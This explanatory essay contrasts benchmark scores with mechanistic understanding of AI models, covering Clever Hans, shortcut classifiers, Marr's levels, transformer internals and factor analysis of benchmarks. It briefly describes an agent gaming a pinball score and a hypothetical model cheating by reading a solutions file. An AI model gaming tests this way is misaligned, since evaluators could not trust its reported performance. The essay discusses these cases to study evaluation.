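# Understanding how an AI model solves a problem, compared with scoring its outputs

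## What a score records and what a mechanism is

Developers and researchers usually judge an AI model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The score summarises how many of the model's outputs count as correct. Finding out how the model produced those outputs is a separate line of work that draws on psychology, statistics and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system, because a system can reach right answers by a method that has little to do with the task. Psychologists documented an early case in 1907 with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its questioners.

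### Right answers by the wrong method

In Berlin in 1904, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, keep track of the calendar and name musical notes. That September, a commission of thirteen people investigated and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. His book *Clever Hans* (1911 in English) reports that Hans tapped out the number on a placard correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. When large blinders kept the questioner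 out of sight, Hans got 2 of 35 right, against 89% with the questioner in view.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. The cue also explained the horse's errors. When the jerk came a moment late, Hans tapped once too often, which looked like an arithmetic mistake. His answers were reliable up to three and a half metres from the questioner and always wrong beyond four and a half, as expected if he was watching the head rather than doing arithmetic.

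Machine-learning researchers later borrowed his name. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates "Clever Hans" behaviour with what the field calls a shortcut: a rule that gives right answers on the test set by using some property of the inputs other than the one the testers had in mind. (The survey puts Hans's cue in the questioners' facial expressions. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get the answer.)

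A well-known case from image recognition follows the same pattern. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that label photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images in twenty categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarizes small patches of an image as statistics and feeds those to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger image collection. The measure was average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a program ranks photographs that contain a given object above those that don't. The network scored much higher over all twenty categories, but the two scored nearly the same on "horse", with 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 for the network.

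To see what each program relied on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides it among the pixels. The large shares fell on the horse and its rider for the network, but on a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade. When the team cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse.

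The tag cannot account for the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse photographs lacked it. Clustering the classifier's relevance maps revealed other cues, including the wooden hurdles at riding shows. The network also had its own shortcut for aeroplanes, relying partly on the strips of padding that make each image square, which are mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. The team had missed this when inspecting the maps by eye.

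Pfungst explained the horse's answers without looking inside it, and the test that confirmed the model relied on the tag also worked by changing the input and observing the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the decade in which the tag went unnoticed as clear evidence that one cannot analyse a model by observing its behaviour. The relevance map gave a reason to suspect the tag. With nearly ten thousand photographs and no idea what to look for, few people would think to cut out that particular corner.

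### Three levels of description

Cutting out the tag and fitting the blinders are both forms of behavioural evaluation, which is any test based only on a system's inputs and outputs. Benchmark scores are the most common form, and designed experiments like Pfungst's are another. A mechanism is the internal parts of a system and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output. Pfungst established which signal Hans responded to, but left open how the horse's eyes and brain turned a jerk of the questioner's head into a movement of the foot.

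An algorithm sits between the two. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the textbook definition, a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. One can describe these steps without describing the machinery that carries them out. The neuroscientist David Marr built this separation into a scheme of three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. He explained the scheme, which much of cognitive science still uses, with the example of a supermarket till.

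The top level is what the till computes and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure. One till might store prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first, and carry whenever the sum exceeds 9. Another might convert each price to binary, add in binary, and convert the total back for the display. Both print the same bill, so they are "weakly equivalent"; to be strongly equivalent, they would also have to use the same algorithm. The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding with pencil and paper may be following the decimal till's procedure exactly, without wires or transistors.

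The levels are only loosely tied to one another, so knowing the top level (what a system computes) does not settle the middle one (which algorithm it uses). The system's behaviour can still give evidence of the algorithm. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. A till that stores prices as binary fractions cannot hold ten pence exactly, so its total may drift very slightly over a long enough bill, while a decimal till's total never will. Marr and a colleague, Tomaso Poggio, gave up their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes mainly because of such behavioural evidence. In their second theory, they kept the same task and changed only the algorithm.

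*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to AI. The top level is the function that shapes the system, the middle level is the solutions the system seems to find, and the bottom level is the network's weights and units (the computer chips hardly matter). Marr thought the top level was the most important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Eberle and colleagues instead want researchers to focus on the middle level, and complain that interpretability researchers have often catalogued small internal parts without a clear hypothesis about the procedure those parts serve. Marr's advice to start at the top is harder to follow for a language model than for a till, because the model's basic training task is to predict text, which doesn't specify what it should compute when somebody asks it for a sum.

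### How a language model computes

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream holds one vector for each token position, and every layer reads these vectors, computes something, and adds the result back in.

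Each layer does this in two steps. The attention module moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for every position, how much to draw from each earlier position and what to copy across. Then a block called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing h for the running vectors on arrival at a layer, the arithmetic is

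h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Since each step only adds, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the earlier parts have written. This is what allows researchers to ask how much a single head or MLP contributed to an answer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer therefore becomes part of the input to the answer.

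The network's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the numbers at a given layer while it processes an input, are different for every input. Someone with full access to the model can record every activation and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. People who use a model through a company's service generally see only text.

### Parts and tools

Researchers can have every number inside a model without knowing what the numbers stand for. A single neuron is one entry in an MLP's internal list, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a concept or an intermediate result. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if it predicts the presence of the concept and changing it changes the model's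 behaviour accordingly.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a particular computation. The parts may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and the connections carry information between them. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by checking whether those parts alone can reproduce the behaviour.

To find out what information a model's activations contain, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from the activations at some layer, for example whether a noun is singular. A successful probe shows that the property can be read off the activations, but not that the model uses it. Showing that requires an intervention, which means changing an activation or removing a component during a run and measuring the effect on the output. Cutting the copyright tag out of the photograph was the same kind of test,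 applied to the input instead of the model's internals.

A probe can only find what its designer thought to look for, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find features they didn't specify in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct each of the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that can have millions of entries. The training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of too many features. People or other language models then work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly.

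### Three separate questions

Whether an answer is right, how the system reached it, and whether that method will work elsewhere are three separate questions, as the cases above show. Discussions of AI often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. Hans gave right answers by watching questioners' heads, and this worked with several people besides von Osten, as long as they knew the answer and stood close enough. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and when given a shipwreck on dry land, it answered "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that outscored humans at an Atari pinball game. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch. This method scores well as long as the software stays the same, but a real pinball machine would register a tilt after a few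 shoves.

Nor does a sound method guarantee success everywhere. A till that adds correctly will still fail on a bill too long for its display.

A score is direct evidence of whether a model's answers are right on the tasks in the test. If the model's later work closely resembles those tasks, that evidence may be enough. Barez and colleagues argue for looking inside models, but they still call behavioural tests essential for quick development and broad safety screening, and they concede that mechanistic analysis is expensive and often incomplete. Behavioural tests can also check whether the model's method works elsewhere by using out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used in training or testing. But somebody has to think of the right inputs. Knowing the model's method should help most where nobody has, and researchers have begun to test whether it does in practice.

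Evidence about method includes theoretical arguments about what behaviour can and cannot reveal, and statistical studies of how scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. Some experimenters alter test questions, much as Pfungst altered his trials, or study the reasoning that models write out before answering. Others, who examine the network's internals, have worked out in full how some small networks operate and traced parts of the computation in large ones. They have also run control experiments to find out when an explanation of the internals is mistaken or is only one of several that fit. A smaller group of studies tests whether people or tools with access to a model's internals do better at a practical task than those that see only its outputs.

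## Theory: why success does not reveal the method

By the mid-1980s, philosophers and psychologists trying to explain human minds had worked out most of the argument against inferring a model's method from its score. The argument does not depend on any discovery about neural networks.

### The argument

Suppose a benchmark has n items, with questions x₁ … xₙ and correct answers y₁ … yₙ. The score of a procedure P is

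score(P) = (number of items for which P(xᵢ) = yᵢ) ÷ n

This formula uses only P's outputs on those n questions, so any procedure that gives the same outputs on them gets the same score. For any finite set of questions there are many such procedures, because a procedure can agree with P on every question in the set and do anything with the rest. We therefore cannot tell from the score alone which procedure produced it.

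An accuracy score also leaves out which answers were right. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 items right could have missed any of about 10¹⁴⁰ sets of 100 items. One model might miss 100 items at random while another misses the 100 that contain a negation, and both would score 90%.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that inferring general intelligence from a benchmark result is a case of affirming the consequent. The inference is that a generally intelligent system would pass the test, this system passed, and therefore it is generally intelligent. Roitblat compares this to missing cookies, which do not reveal who took them. Similarly, a pass does not reveal whether the test-taker knew the answers or only the answer key. One of his examples is Winogrande, a benchmark of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, which its designers meant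 as a test of common sense. Ten models had scored above 85% on it, but the scores alone do not show how any of them did so, and some may have relied only on associations between words.

As a point of deduction this is correct, but Roitblat goes too far when he calls it impossible to infer the means from the success. By Bayes' rule, for two candidate methods A and B,

odds of A over B after a pass = odds before × P(pass | A) ÷ P(pass | B)

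If both methods would pass equally often, the result does not change the odds between them. If B would nearly always fail, a pass is strong evidence against B. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point about science in general in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984). He accepted that an unlimited number of models fit any finite set of observations, but noted that this is also true in physics, where somebody could still devise laws that fit both a flat Earth and every measurement to date. That doesn't stop anyone from looking for the Earth's true shape, since a theory that needs a new patch for every new observation explains nothing. How much a score reveals about method depends on which rival methods are plausible and how differently they would score.

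### A machine that only looks things up

The best-known rival method is pure lookup. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which at least one party's replies make sense, perhaps by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say, and store the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth.

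This machine would converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

Block's conclusion is stronger than the one about scores, because his machine replies sensibly in every possible hour-long conversation, not just in a sample of them. He concluded that even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour would leave open whether it is intelligent. Other philosophers dispute this, including Hanoch Ben-Yami, who argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it, reveals that it is not intelligent. Block had already considered one possible sign of this in its behaviour, which is that a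 list of replies written last year could not cover a question about this year's news. He answered that a castaway who has heard no news for decades can still be intelligent.

The dispute does not matter to someone who only wants an hour of sensible conversation, because the machine would provide it. The argument about finite samples matters more in practice, since two systems that give the same answers on a test may give different answers to later questions.

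Block also thought that an unfamiliar method can be a good one. He imagined Martians who behave just like people but process information quite differently, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that.

### Ruling out lookup

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself calculated that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. But logical possibility is not enough to explain how an existing model works, and the size of the list can rule out that the model uses one.

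A model could do three-digit addition by looking up answers in a table. There are 1,000 × 1,000 pairs of numbers from 000 to 999, so the table would need a million entries, and a large language model has ample room for that. A table for two twenty-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries. According to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Google's PaLM 2 has 340 billion weights and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Even if each token had been a different twenty-digit sum, the training would have covered fewer than one sum in 10²⁷. Getting most of a thousand randomly drawn three-digit sums right therefore doesn't show whether a model is looking them up, but a model that gets the same score on twenty-digit sums is not.

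This inference from success to method is sound, but besides the score it needs an upper limit on what the model could have stored, which is a fact about the model's internals. Block made much the same point about a proposal inspired by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that intelligence must avoid an exponential explosion of search. He pointed out that anyone who adds this condition to the definition of intelligence has already conceded that internal processing matters.

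Millière and Buckner suggest treating lookup as the null hypothesis for language models until the evidence refutes it. This hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously because neural networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to learn, and language models sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text. But Millière and Buckner conclude that the models can also blend patterns from that text into new outputs, which no stored list could contain.

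Many procedures remain after lookup is ruled out. A system could add column by column from the right, convert to binary and back like one of Marr's tills, or cut the numbers into blocks of three digits and use the million-entry table on each block, passing carries between them. These are all correct, but some other procedures are only nearly correct. One such procedure works out all the columns at once and decides whether a column receives a carry by checking only the five columns to its right. It finds the nearest of the five whose two digits do not add up to nine. If they add up to ten or more, a carry arrives, and if they add up to eight or less, it doesn't. When the two digits add up to nine in all five columns, the carry depends on columns further to the right, and the procedure treats it as absent.

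It goes wrong only when a carry has to travel through at least five columns of nine. With random digits, a column starts a carry with probability 0.45 and adds up to nine with probability 0.1. A long enough chain can start in any of fifteen columns of a twenty-digit sum, so the chance of an error is about

15 × 0.45 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00007

or seven sums in 100,000. On a test of 1,000 random sums, this procedure gets a perfect score about 93% of the time. It gets 99,999,999,999,999,999,999 + 1 wrong every time. A tester who suspects trouble with carries will try that sum at once, while a tester who draws sums at random will need about 15,000 of them, on average, to see a single error. The image classifier that relied on a copyright tag had a gap of this kind, and experimenters have found others in trained language models.

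### Behaviour beyond right and wrong

Marr's two tills are only weakly equivalent. Pylyshyn wanted psychologists to aim for models that are strongly equivalent to the mind, which for him meant sharing its basic operations as well as its algorithm. He included the basic operations because every algorithm takes some steps for granted. For example, a program that fetches an entry from a table in one step cannot run directly on a machine that can only move along a tape, symbol by symbol. Someone would first have to build the fetching out of smaller steps.

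Many psychologists thought they could not establish strong equivalence, because weak equivalence already means a match in behaviour, and behaviour is all a psychologist can observe. Pylyshyn answered that there are different kinds of behaviour. People give answers, but they also take time over them and can describe their thoughts as they work. He proposed comparing how a system's effort grows with its input. A machine that can go straight to an entry by name takes about the same number of steps however long the table is, while a tape machine imitating the same lookup takes a number of steps that grows as the square of the number of entries. The shape of this growth curve is more informative than total time, since one machine may just be faster than another. Pylyshyn considered a match in that shape necessary for strong equivalence, but not sufficient.

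Wrong answers can be as useful as timings. Pylyshyn cites BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published in 1978. Brown and Burton found, from the errors alone, that seemingly random, silly mistakes followed from detailed rules, some of them faulty. A score hides this pattern because it counts every such mistake as zero.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that timings and spoken thoughts cannot favour one computational model over another unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. On this view, psychologists have to study the procedures and the brain together. If this is right, it applies to AI as well, but the inside of an AI model is much easier to examine than a brain.

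Response time is a poorer guide to how a problem was solved for language models than for people. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, so it spends about as much computation per token on a hard question as on an easy one of the same length. The amount of text the model writes before it answers does vary, but researchers have had to investigate separately whether that text records the method the model used.

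### What a score does support

If testers draw 1,000 items at random from a large pool and a model gets 90% of them right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The model's success rate on the whole pool then very probably lies between 88% and 92%. A second random draw of 1,000 items should give a score within about 2.6 points of the first 95% of the time. The calculation is the same for a neural network and a lookup table, so someone who only wants to know how often the model will be right on items like these doesn't need to know how it works.

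The guarantee covers later use only to the extent that later questions resemble the pool. It assumes that the testers drew items at random, that the items were not in the training data, and that the mix of questions stays the same. An accountant whose figures contain long runs of nines would see the five-column procedure fail far more often than seven times in 100,000. Hans also did well only with questioners who knew the answer. The guarantee does not apply at all when a fraudster chooses the inputs, because they are no longer drawn at random.

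A test can miss rare failures even when conditions stay the same. A system that fails on an average of three items in every 1,000 has about a one in twenty chance of completing a 1,000-item test without an error. That failure rate would hardly matter in a spelling checker, but it would matter in a system that prescribes drugs to millions of people.

A score is the right kind of answer to the question of how often a model is correct on items like those in the test. Using a score is a category error only when the question is about the model's method or about conditions the test did not cover, which a score cannot answer however good the test. A score reported alone also leaves out the conditions behind it. If a model gained unauthorized access to the file of solutions, it would get a perfect score, and readers could not tell from the number that it had cheated.

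### Answers that anyone can check

For some tasks people don't need the statistics either, because they can check each answer by itself. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. An internal version of the company's model Claude found an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*), and the proof has passed a machine check.

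The formal version is in Lean, a language that lets a small program called a kernel verify every step of a proof. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that it independently recompiled the proof in a clean environment, ran it through three different kernels and found no steps left blank. It also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

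The result is correct whether the model found it through insight, by trying thousands of constructions, or by a method nobody has named. It also makes a claim by Roitblat out of date. He wrote in 2025 that the models of the time could report insights that people had already published, but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer.

A kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The remedy is to compare the formal statement with the intended one, as the auditors of the invariant subspace proof did. This comparison is another check on the output and does not require looking inside the model.

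Knowing the method would add something else. One solved problem is weak evidence about which problems the model can solve next, and an account of how it solved the first might improve the forecast. It would also help to separate discovery from recall. Of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked, Novaknown reports, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. Those 14 are no less true than the rest, but they are weaker evidence that a model can find something new. (People learned this by searching the literature, which is often the cheaper way.)

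How a model found a proof is also a separate question from why the theorem is true. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean that no human has read. Mathematicians who want to understand the hypothesis will have to study those lines, and even then they may not learn how Claude found the proof.

Most work has no such check. No kernel can verify a diagnosis or a business plan, and sometimes an answer is acceptable while the reason for it is not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. The translation is valid because Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence gives none. The model may have followed the linguistic default or assumed that doctors are men, and the sentence does not show which. Testing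 hundreds of sentences about nurses and engineers could show a tendency across translations, but not the reason for this one. The difference matters where the law forbids decisions based on a protected characteristic.

### If performance is all that matters

Someone who uses AI to play chess or find tumours may reply that they only want performance. Roitblat agrees that benchmarks are appropriate when the task being tested is itself the goal, and in such cases he sees little reason to care whether the computer works as a person would. Defenders of studying mechanisms have to show what this user is missing.

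Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model's internals can itself be an evaluation. They want to extend benchmarks, not dismiss them. With a good explanation, developers could trace a known failure to its cause and repair it, detect a faulty mechanism behind right answers, or predict failures that nobody has seen yet. For this to work, they say, the explanation must be falsifiable and reproducible, and it must yield predictions. They concede that many current explanations don't meet these requirements.

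This position is a good answer to the user who cares only about performance, because repairing a model or forecasting its errors helps performance. Someone who had found the five-column procedure inside a network could name the sums it gets wrong without drawing 15,000 at random, but would still confirm the prediction by running the network once and checking its outputs. Lee and colleagues make interpretability more useful by requiring its findings to be tested against outputs, so their proposal departs less from ordinary testing than its title suggests.

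Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, make a bolder claim. In their view intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and the finished product is only a trace of it. They define the process by seven features:

- producing many attempts and revising them
- returning to the same material over time
- tolerating uncertainty
- responding to the material as it resists
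- judging which problems are worth solving
- being answerable to others
- being changed by the practice

They think Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too strict for comparing brains and computers, so they rename it "hard equivalence". They instead call two systems strongly equivalent to the extent that the systems share the seven features, regardless of how each one realises them. Even a swarm of bees choosing a nest site goes through the basic cycle of trial and revision.

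Their main illustration is Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's original choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use the instructions' meaning. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to people. The evidence arguably shows that even the outputs differ, since people would presumably choose differently if the instructions changed. A behavioural experiment was enough to show this.

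The looser definition is little help in predicting where a system will fail, because two systems could share all seven features and still add numbers by different procedures, one of them faulty. The user who wants tumours found could accept the definition without changing anything. Block could answer the objection that he was merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning by pointing to the man relaying chess moves, whom few people would call a genius. The objection is harder for Richardson and colleagues to answer, because it is less obvious that a system which solved hard problems alone and at the first attempt would lack intelligence.

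Richardson and colleagues make a stronger case when they discuss learners. They cite evidence that students with unrestricted use of a generative AI tool do better than their peers while they have it, but once it is removed, they do worse than students who never had one. A teacher who looked only at the assisted work would see an improvement. The method matters here because it affects the students' later performance.

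## The statistics of scores: how many dimensions they have

A single accuracy score doesn't show how a model solves a problem, but developers rarely publish just one. Google released its Gemini 3 model with a table of results on nineteen benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calls this practice commonplace in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Nineteen benchmarks could in principle measure nineteen unrelated properties of a model. Critics often complain that scores give a one-dimensional picture, and researchers can test this literally by collecting the scores of many models on many benchmarks and working out how many dimensions it takes to describe the scores.

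### Counting dimensions in a table of scores

Suppose five models take four tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Algebra | Coding | Reading | History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 50 | 30 | 34 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 42 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 52 | 52 | 68 | 68 | 60 |
| D | 62 | 70 | 70 | 78 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 86 | 74 | 70 | 80 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlation is 0.94 between algebra and coding, and 0.58 between algebra and history. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. It first rescales each test to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives z₁ to z₄. It then chooses weights w₁ to w₄, whose squares must add up to 1, to make the variance of

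w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

as large as possible. In this table the best weights are equal, so the first component ranks the models by their average. It accounts for 79% of the variance. The second component, which must not correlate with the first, is algebra and coding minus reading and history, and it accounts for 18%. A third accounts for the last 3%. A buyer who saw only the averages would know most of how these models differ, but would pick B over A for coding and get the worse coder.

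Factor analysis is a close relative. It assumes that a model's scores x come from a few hidden factors f, by way of a table of loadings L, plus an error e peculiar to each test:

x = Lf + e

Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis uses the same equation as factor analysis but without the error term, so the formatting quirks of a single test can affect its components. The percentages of variance from the two methods are not quite comparable, because factor analysts often report a share of only the variance that the tests have in common. To decide how many components or factors to keep, researchers commonly use parallel analysis, which compares them with those from a same-sized table of random numbers.

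### One large factor and several small ones

The early results conflicted. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors of broadly similar size, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) found one dominant component. Most analyses from 2026 also find one, including *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026).

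| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | first component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | five factors, the first with 72% of the common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component 90% |
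| Zhu | 96 | 12 | first component 79%, the only one to pass parallel analysis |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the conflict. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of pure language modelling, such as predicting the next word of English tweets. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do worse on the language modelling factor (a correlation of −0.50) and better on the reasoning factor (0.44), which helps separate the two factors. The study was also small, and its three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict as a sign that researchers do not yet have a broad enough range of tests.

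Other test batteries have produced different results. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks and found two dimensions, with the first component accounting for only 39% of the variance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains and found a dominant factor of its own, which accounted for 81.5% of the variance.

The first factor's share of the variance also depends on the units of the scores. When Kearns analysed raw accuracies, his largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and the next for 16%. When he allowed for guessing and converted the accuracies to log-odds, the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns suspects that the original dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, and he proposes a model in which size feeds into the factors. But that model gives almost the same shares (41%, 36% and 14%) as the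 conversion alone, so the conversion, not the allowance for size, broke up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a log-odds conversion had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

Zhu also tried predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, the plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. It appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. The smaller dimensions therefore seem to carry some information even though parallel analysis rejects them.

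Researchers can learn more by keeping the answers to individual questions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography* for more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They settled on a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but the instruction-following factor did not. Models trained on instructions tended to be higher on the instruction-following factor and lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of loosely defined reasoning problems. Hardy and colleagues also point out that two models can have identical scores on all six benchmarks and still differ in their underlying factors.

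So the complaint is roughly right about the large differences between models, but the smaller differences can still matter to somebody choosing between two good models. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by the general factor, the order changed little overall (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there.

### An index of general capability

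Some organisations take the dominant factor at face value and publish it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, Epoch AI explains, even though few models have taken all of them. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them so that

expected score of m on b = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Benchmarks that have been run on some of the same models can be combined into one scale, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if the two were never run on the same benchmarks. This is useful because models soon reach the top of any single benchmark.

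The case for one number rests on how well benchmarks agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares its units to IQ points, whose spacing depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

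Epoch AI also looked at what remains after removing the main component, which accounts for about half the variance in its data. Only one other component came close to passing parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to tests of agents that operate computers and do office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst couldn't name it until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The component reflected Anthropic's priorities: the five models highest on it were all versions of the company's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

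### Why a common factor need not be a common mechanism

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, and that ability is all developers can improve. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since concentrating on agentic coding did not also make a company's models outstanding at mathematics.

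A short calculation shows how little the size of the main component can settle. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

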